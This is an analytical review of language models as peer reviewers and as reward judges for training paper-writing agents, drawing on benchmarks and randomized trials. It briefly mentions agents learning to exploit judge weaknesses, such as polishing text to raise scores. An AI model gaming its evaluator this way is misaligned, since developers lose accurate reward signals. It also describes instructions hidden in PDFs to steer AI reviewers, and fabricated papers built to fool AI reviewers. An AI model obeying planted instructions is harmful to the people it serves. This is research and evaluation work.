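Many models give higher scores on average than human reviewers do. In the 60-paper experiment, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the official reviewers gave 4.3, even though the prompt told both models to keep "incredibly high standards". But Li and colleagues found large differences between model families. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above people, depending on the conference, whereas GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below people. The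 inflation was largest for weak papers. Most models, including some that rated papers strictly, also reported more confidence than people did.

The differences persist in newer models. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 on a scale from 0 to 10, as part of a study of how statements about AI use affect ratings. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When the papers stated that their authors had used no AI, the ratings were:

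| AI reviewer | Average rating | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026, so none of these models' scores would have produced a realistic acceptance rate. The models' rankings of the papers also differed, with rank correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. The models did little or no reasoning before giving a rating, which may have made their scores cruder.

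Scores can shift even between versions of the same model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol gave 24 papers a median percentile of 65, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave them a median of 56.5. A developer who switches judges during a training run could mistake such a shift for a change in the agent.

It does no harm, though, if a single judge is equally generous to every candidate. Adding three points to every score doesn't change which of n candidates is best, and it cancels out of the advantage formula, which subtracts the group's mean. The generosity does matter with a fixed cutoff. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* describes a model whose verdicts barely agreed with the true decisions (a kappa of 0.05) when a score of 6 counted as acceptance. Kappa rose to 0.29 when the cutoff was set so that the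 model rejected about the right share of papers, so its ranking of the papers was more informative than its verdicts at the first cutoff suggested.

Generous scoring does cause trouble when it pushes scores together. If a judge gives nearly every draft an 8, the drafts in most groups will tie, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. Overrating weak papers in particular shrinks the score difference between bad and good work, which training relies on.

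### Does the same model give the same score twice?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that reviews the same paper twice can give it different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland experiment in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had each model review 200 ICLR papers ten times, collecting nearly 14,000 reviews in total. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

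Voss's description of this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task seems too harsh, because requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If nine runs give a paper a 6 and one gives it an 8, the paper counts as inconsistent, although two runs chosen at random would agree 80% of the time. All ten scores were within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) measured the spread by having each model review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for one paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 imply a standard deviation of 1.23 among people scoring the same paper. Rerunning Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore changes a score about as much as replacing one human reviewer with another,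 and rerunning GPT-5.5 changes it less than half as much.

When *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* also gave the models each paper's references and appendices, GPT-6 Astra's rating stayed the same for all 22 papers tested and Claude Opus 5.5's for all 24. This is surprising because recent models draw many of their criticisms from appendices. Perhaps those criticisms have little effect on the rating, or perhaps the models would have found other criticisms in the main text without the appendices.

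A judge can also be highly repeatable because it barely distinguishes between papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade AI agents' attempts at open research problems against a detailed checklist. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on some of the pass-or-fail decisions, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent because it failed every submission. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual checklist items, but its inconsistencies fell more often on items that decided whether a submission passed.

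### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

It is tempting to add a second model and trust the score when the two agree. The correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the problem. If they agreed only because each partly tracked the opinion that human reviewers share, their correlation should have been about

$$0.61 \times 0.28 \approx 0.17$$

The observed value is almost three times this estimate, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (0.27 to 0.66) is above it. So the models' scores probably share an influence that doesn't affect human scores. It could be a real merit that human reviewers overlook, such as careful proofs, or a bias toward confident abstracts, and the correlation would be the same in either case.

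Questions with known answers can show whether models agree because they are right or because they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Shared error is therefore a likely explanation when models agree about papers, though these results don't prove that the models are wrong.

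Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If $k$ judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at $c$, their average is only as good as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

independent judges. Wei and colleagues found that eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Since one model was about as good as one person, the formula implies a $c$ between 0.24 and 0.33. However many such models a developer adds, $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/c$, so the whole panel would be worth only three or four people. This is a rough estimate, because human reviewers' errors also correlate somewhat. Wei and colleagues found the models' errors to be two to four times as correlated as theirs.

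Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models on the panel read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The NIH's mock panels behaved similarly. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

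In the same experiment, nine AI systems acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that difference was inevitable because the human reviews had informed the real decisions. Still, a developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted the panel's answer on all of those papers.

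### How similar are the reviews themselves?

Baumann and colleagues also measured whether AI reviews read alike. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They averaged this in two ways:

- **Within papers**, between different reviewers' reviews of the same paper. A high value means that a second review adds little.
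- **Across papers**, between reviews of different papers. A high value suggests that the reviewer writes much the same thing whatever the paper contains.

Reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.88 for the two models and 0.81 for official reviewers. Much of the human figure came from summaries, which resemble each other because they describe the same paper. When only weaknesses and questions were compared, the human figure fell to 0.66 and the models' figure to 0.84. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.47 for official reviewers, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase appeared in more than 1% of the official ones.

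The effect was much weaker in the real ICLR reviews, where similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Comparing only reviews of similar length halved the gap. Real reviewers used many models and prompts, while the experiment used two models with one prompt and a fixed format, so much of the similarity in the experiment probably came from its set-up. But the experiment may be more relevant to training, because a developer would normally run one judge with one prompt thousands of times. Neither comparison shows directly that the reviews make the same arguments, since the vectors also capture style.

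### Can a specialised model predict scores better than a person?

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reviewer model called CycleReviewer on about 4,200 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. It supplies the reward for a model that writes papers. CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers, from harshest to kindest, and outputs their average score.

Weng and colleagues tested CycleReviewer on 782 other papers by setting one human reviewer aside and using the average of the remaining reviewers' scores as a stand-in for the true score. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance from that stand-in, was 1.16 points for the human reviewer and 0.92 for CycleReviewer. This is a reduction of 21%, although the figure in the abstract is 26.89%. General-purpose models of the time did worse than both, with an error of 2.24 for GPT-4o.

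CycleReviewer does predict the average better than one person, but this measure rewards cautious guesses. The calculation is easiest with squared errors. Suppose the quality that reviewers see in common has variance $q$ across papers, each person's error has variance $v$, and the stand-in is an average of $n$ people. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{one person: } v + \frac{v}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{the same average score for every paper: } q + \frac{v}{n}$$

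The constant guess, which can be made without reading the paper, beats a human expert whenever $q$ is smaller than $v$, that is, when one reviewer's reliability is below 0.5. Most estimates of that reliability are around 0.3.

CycleReviewer's mean squared error was 1.43, against 2.34 for one human reviewer. It isn't clear that CycleReviewer did better by this measure than giving every paper the same score. With the dataset's average of 3.2 reviews per paper, a constant guess would have had an error of about 1.4 if reliability were 0.3, and 1.8 if it were 0.4. Hatzel and colleagues included a constant guess as a baseline in their own experiment. Guessing 2.5 for every paper, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave a mean absolute error of 0.64, lower than the best language model's 0.70.

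CycleReviewer predicted 74.2% of acceptance decisions correctly, compared with 75.4% for one human reviewer and about 53% for giving every paper the same verdict. It is clearly better than a constant guess, which would be useless as a reward because every draft would tie. Unlike CycleReviewer's scores, the human scores had influenced the decisions, so nearly matching a person here is more impressive than the lower error.

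Newer specialised models still outperform general ones. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict acceptance reached an AUC of 0.759 on ICLR papers, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.5. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the model's predictions correlated with later citations at about 0.25, roughly as well as the human review scores did.

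## What happened when reviewers were given AI help at random?

In two large randomized trials, AI help made human reviews slightly longer but had almost no effect on average scores or acceptance rates. Random assignment matters because reviewers who choose to use a language model may differ from those who don't, for example by being busier or less sure of the subject.

### The ICLR 2025 feedback agent

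In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a system that sent reviewers private comments on their reviews. Before reviewing began, they randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups. In the first group, no reviews would get feedback. In the second, a random half of each paper's reviews would, and in the third, all of them would. Across the three groups, they assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and 22,364 to serve as controls.

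An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the agent read it alongside the paper, without seeing the scores. It looked for three kinds of problem:

- vague or unjustified comments, such as a complaint about limited novelty that names no earlier work
- questions that the paper already answers
- unprofessional remarks, such as attacks on the authors

The agent was not supposed to suggest new criticisms. Most of its comments were about vagueness, because it could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain of the mistake and could quote the relevant passage.

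The agent made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two calls drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth corrected errors and removed trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Four automatic tests, also run by language models, then checked that the feedback

1. suggested an improvement instead of merely praising the reviewer,
2. addressed the reviewer and not the paper's authors,
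3. added something to what the reviewer had already written, and
4. had the correct format.

If the feedback failed any of the four tests, the agent started again, and after a second failure it sent no feedback. The fourth call was meant to check whether a comment was true, and none of the tests checked this.

The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews and failed its tests on another 829. The remaining 18,946 reviews, slightly fewer than the "20K" in the paper's title, received an average of three or four comments each.

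One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The authors could answer the new question more easily, but the exchange gave the reviewer no obvious reason to change the score.

### Effects on what reviewers wrote

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This gap of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the agent classified as already good enough. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews, so the gap is still at least 13 points.

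Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added 80 words on average. Across the whole feedback group, including those who ignored the comments, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group. A language model classified 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions as adopted, and its labels agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, so it doesn't represent the typical review in the trial. The researchers may also have favored the revised reviews for being longer, as evaluators did with padded reviews in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment by Goldberg and colleagues. But the ICLR revisions often added specific requests or references,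 so some of the preference was probably deserved.

### Effects on scores and acceptance

Feedback also led to longer discussions with authors, but it barely changed what reviewers thought of the papers:

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average author reply to a review | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average reviewer response to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
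| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviewers given feedback changed their scores a little more often, but the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. Acceptance rates also did not differ significantly between papers with no selected reviews (about 3,850) and papers with at least one (about 7,700). The difference was 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a gain of two or three points.

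This result is roughly what one would expect from the agent's design, since the agent never saw the scores and was instructed to ignore any comment about them. Zou and Thakkar say in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the result fits the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against a paper. An agent that looked for errors in the papers under review might have changed scores more.

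Other venues have adopted similar tools. ACL Rolling Review's REVAS checks reviews for ten common lazy objections, such as that a method is too simple or a topic too niche, according to *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*.

### The ICML 2026 policy experiment

At ICML 2026, the organizers randomized the rules on using language models instead of giving reviewers a particular tool. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

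Authors could insist on the ban, and reviewers could state a preference, so the experiment covered only people who had left the choice open. It randomized in two ways:

- **Papers.** Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, 1,686 moved to the ban at random. Only reviewers under the ban could review these.
- **Reviewers.** Among reviewers willing to follow either policy, 1,008 received the ban and 912 the limited permission. Kim and colleagues then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers.

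The comparison of papers gave these averages:

| | Ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Paper score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences in averages were statistically significant. Reviews were about 7% longer under the limited permission, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings, which suggests the chairs were partly rewarding length.

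This comparison understates the difference between the policies, because papers under the limited permission could also have reviewers under the ban. Judging by the numbers of papers and reviews, only about 60% of those papers' reviews came from people allowed to use a model.

Comparing reviewers of the same paper avoids that problem, and the average difference in score was then 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviews were 5.5% longer under the limited permission, but area chairs rated the two sets equally. Yet in a survey after the review process had ended, 76% of reviewers who had used a language model said it had improved their reviews, and about as many said it had saved them time.

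*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found in observational data that LLM-assisted reviews gave middling scores more often than other reviews did. The experiment gives little evidence that the models caused this. If they had, papers' average scores should have been closer together under the limited permission than under the ban. The standard deviations were 0.72 and 0.74 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps reviewers who are unsure about a paper are more likely both to consult a model and to choose a middling score.

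### How much did noncompliance hide?

Many reviewers broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking the model for strengths and weaknesses. Some blamed their workload or said they didn't know which uses were allowed. One reviewer admitted they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

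The organizers also caught some reviewers who broke the ban directly, by hiding an instruction in each PDF for any language model reading it to include two chosen phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

Noncompliance weakens the comparison because the trial assigned policies, not use. If as many reviewers had used models under the ban as under the limited permission, the two groups would have been doing the same thing, and their scores would have matched whatever effect the models had. Suppose the policy affects scores only by changing whether people use a model. Then

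$$\text{effect of the policy} = (u_{\text{permitted}} - u_{\text{banned}}) \times \text{effect of use}$$

where $u$ is the share of reviewers who used a model under each policy. To estimate the effect of use, one divides the measured effect by the difference in use, which also widens its confidence interval.

The two estimates of that difference are far apart. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers with limited permission reported using AI, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban, a difference of 69 percentage points. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, classified 35.4% of the randomized reviews as human-written under the limited permission and 48.2% under the ban, a difference of 13 points.

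| Source of the estimate | Difference in use | Effects of use on a score (1–6) that the trial can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Detector | 13 points | −0.5 to 0.6 |

Model use had practically no effect on average scores according to the survey's figures, but according to the detector's figures it could have shifted them by half a point in either direction. That is a large shift, since papers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

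The true figure is probably in between. Fewer than a tenth of reviewers answered the survey, the organizers excluded those they had caught, and people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. The survey also included reviewers who had chosen the ban themselves and were more likely to obey it. But the detector can't identify reviewers who used a model only to understand a paper, and it may flag a review that a person wrote and a model only polished.

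Even with perfect compliance, the experiment would have tested mild help. Among reviewers who used a model, 74% used it to polish text and 67% to understand the paper. A near-zero effect from these uses is weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers asked a model for a verdict, or read a complete AI review before writing their own, as the AAAI conference allowed in a 2026 pilot.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

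NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to observe use directly. It randomly assigns participating reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper:

1. They review without help.
2. They can talk to a language model inside the reviewing website, with little guidance.
3. They can use the same kind of model, but with more structured guidance.

The website records everything reviewers type and everything the model answers, so the researchers won't need surveys or detectors to learn how reviewers used the model. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

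Reviewers in the first condition could still use another chatbot, although NeurIPS forbids sharing submissions with unapproved models. Both reviewers and authors had to consent, so the participating reviewers may be more comfortable with AI and more willing to follow the rules than average. NeurIPS had published no results by early December 2026.

### What this means for human scores as a reward

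A clear, specific review can still have an inaccurate score. At ICLR, about 92% of reviewers who received feedback changed none of their scores before the authors replied, so most of the clearer reviews kept their original scores. A developer who trained a reward model only on reviews that area chairs rated highly might therefore get longer explanations but no more accurate scores.

The ICLR and ICML trials also didn't measure accuracy. They compared average scores, which can stay the same while individual scores get better or worse. Suppose half the papers are polished and half are roughly written, and reviewers who use a model score the polished ones 0.3 points higher and the rough ones 0.3 points lower than they would without it. The average won't move, but an agent trained on those scores will learn to polish its writing. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to check whether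 the policy affected scores differently for different kinds of paper. They could also compare how well reviewers agree under each policy, or which group's scores better predict how the papers turn out.

Scores from human reviewers are also no longer free of AI influence. Even among ICML reviews subject to a ban on AI use, the detector classified only about half as human-written. The labels used by Baumann and colleagues mark about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the ICML survey, 47% had also used a model for their duties, most often to polish their writing or to combine a paper's reviews.

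If an agent learns to exploit a weakness of language models, some human reviewers may share that weakness because they consulted a similar model. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid the problem, but they cover older research and can't be used to score an agent's new papers. To score those, a developer would need reviewers who work under supervision, or at least on a system that logs their use of AI.

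## Are AI reviews better than human ones, and do they catch errors?

Authors and editors often prefer recent AI reviews to human ones, and AI systems find a larger share of planted errors than human reviewers did in older experiments. But most of this evidence comes from papers written in good faith and concerns the text of the reviews, not their scores. When researchers had a language model write papers about experiments that never took place, LLM reviewers gave as many as 82% of the papers scores high enough for acceptance.

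### The Harvard comparison

The most favourable evidence for AI reviews comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise academics on drafts before they submit to a journal. The sample covers every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, with 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

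Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and the other with a custom prompt and access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

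The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two the preference changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that one review in each pair came from a model, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

Language models may prefer text by other language models, so King and Worthington used a reviewer and a judge from different companies. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept their advantage when the human reviews were of similar length or had been rewritten in the AI's style. The length check matters because even experienced reviewers rated padded reviews higher in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment. When GPT-5.5 read the full manuscript as well as the reviews, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

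These checks control for style better than for shared priorities. If GPT-5.5 and Claude both give more weight to a missing robustness test than to an uninteresting question, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's review however it is worded. The editors' judgments are some protection against this, but they covered only ten pairs of reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that the editors also hadn't read the manuscripts. They could therefore judge whether a review looked specific and helpful, but not whether it was right.

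Erz (2026) lists other criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model had generated the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. These are good reasons not to extend the result to fields such as history or theoretical physics. But they seem unlikely to reverse such a lopsided result, and Erz agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

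King and Worthington did not test whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers, or whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish. The guidelines told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a particular standard, so the experiment compared only their advice.

### How often are the criticisms wrong?

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims as incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). The AI reviews in this check came from the condition without tools.

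A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that the manuscript couldn't settle counted toward the total but not as errors. The check therefore mainly measures misreading, which language models may well do less often than people. It would miss a reviewer who understood the paper but demanded a test that makes no sense in that field.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists who could notice such mistakes. The scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of papers in their own subfields, drawn from 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

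| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher fully positive rate than the best human. Most of the models' mistakes came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and supplements, or overstating minor issues.

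The models could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. This favours the models, which could leave out their weaker points. But the scientists chose the best human reviewer of each paper after rating the criticisms, which favours that reviewer. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human reviewer 49% of the time.

It isn't clear that AI reviewers are now more accurate than good human ones. King and Worthington used a newer model and compared it with all the human reviewers, not only the best one for each paper, and either choice could explain part of the difference. The stricter definition of an error probably matters too. In both studies, AI reviews were at least competitive with human ones.

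King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with different results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written each review. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results don't strictly conflict, because an editor can prefer a review that covers fewer points.

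### One AI review for every paper at AAAI

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews on a much larger scale. For its 2026 meeting, it gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

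The system examined each paper in five stages:

1. the story, or how the paper presents its problem and contribution
2. the presentation
3. the evaluations
4. correctness
5. significance

The AI reviewer could run Python code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

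Participants could rate any review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. On the other three, participants thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors, and make unhelpful suggestions.

Some of the AI reviews' lead may come from differences in who rated them. Authors supplied 65% of the 3,825 ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the 2,009 ratings of AI reviews. The NeurIPS 2022 study showed that authors tend to rate a review harshly when it recommends rejection. The AI reviews made no accept-or-reject recommendations, and the preference for them was weaker among reviewers and area chairs. All the raters also knew which reviews were AI-generated, and fewer than a tenth of the AI reviews received a rating.

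About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have had trouble catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Some respondents also worried that authors would start writing for the AI.

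### How many errors do reviewers find?

A more direct test is to put known errors into a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. The classic experiments come from medicine. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers with nine major errors each to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

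A single human reviewer in these experiments therefore found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Several reviewers together should do better. If each of three independent reviewers has a 25% chance of noticing an error, at least one of them will notice it with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^3 \approx 0.58$$

The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone.

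Human reviewers also miss errors that take no expertise to find. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported about 100 references to nonexistent works in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Reviewers rarely look up every reference, though, and a false one doesn't necessarily undermine a paper's results.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on papers from the previous year's conference. A language model edited each paper's source file to introduce one weakness, such as a flaw in the evaluation, and another model judged whether the system's review identified it. The system found 63.9% of 783 planted weaknesses, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%). Its significance stage had found 53.2% of the significance problems, but the final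 reviews omitted some of those findings.

The system's 64% and the human reviewers' 25–33% come from different fields, decades and kinds of error, so the gap is only suggestive. A language model may also spot weaknesses more easily when another language model planted them.

The SPOT benchmark, from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), collects published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors. Llama 4 Scout found none of the errors in equations and proofs, even with four attempts.

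A year later, models could find many more of those errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested the tool (PAT) on SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers with errors in an equation or proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors on its own and 89.7% as part of PAT, which uses much more computation per paper. The sample was small, since these percentages fit 16 and 26 errors out of 29. The corrections and retractions are also public, so a newer model may have read about some of them in training.

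### The cost of false alarms

These detection rates all measure recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. A reviewer can reach 100% recall by objecting to every sentence, so precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is as important. Precision is much harder to measure because someone has to check every reported error.

On SPOT, o3's precision was 6.1%, or about 15 unconfirmed reports for every confirmed error. This figure probably understates its precision, because the benchmark counts any error that isn't on its list as a false alarm, and published papers surely contain errors that nobody has noticed. PAT's 89.7% is also a recall figure, so it doesn't reflect how many correct steps the tool wrongly flagged.

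Authors seem to find PAT's reports worth reading. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that about 4,500 papers went through it before the ICML 2026 deadline. Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 73% called the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35% said that PAT had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but the time spent on fixes suggests that the gaps were usually real.

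False alarms do more damage when a tool scores papers than when it gives authors feedback. Suppose 10% of papers contain a fatal error, and a tool flags 90% of those and 20% of sound papers. Out of 1,000 papers, it will flag 90 flawed ones and 180 sound ones. An author can check the flagged passage and dismiss a mistaken objection, but if every flag lowers a paper's score, the tool will penalize two sound papers for every flawed one.

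### Papers about experiments that never happened

Whereas the errors in SPOT were accidental, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI reviewers handle papers designed to mislead. Given only a topic, GPT-5 wrote complete machine-learning papers with invented data, graphs and results. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers, and their average score determined acceptance.

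Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At a score of 7, the panel would accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did, 31.7%. The laxer threshold, 6.67, was the lowest score at which an estimated half or more of the real papers scoring at least that high had been accepted.

| What the fabricated paper did | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
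|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose flattering comparisons and left out error margins | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added precise statistics and tidy extra experiments | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Included a proof with a subtle gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All of these | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The often-quoted 82% is the highest figure in the table and depends on the more lenient threshold. The two thresholds differ by a single point from one of the three reviewers, and that point changed the outcome for 15 to 18% of the papers. Even at the stricter threshold, every kind of fabricated paper did at least as well as real submissions, and those that claimed extraordinary gains did twice as well.

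Reviewers sometimes raised integrity concerns about a paper but still gave it an accepting score. o3 gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini the figure reached 100%, but it flagged only about four papers per strategy. A developer who kept the scores but discarded the review text would lose these warnings.

Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. (Some of the additional acceptances may have been real papers.)

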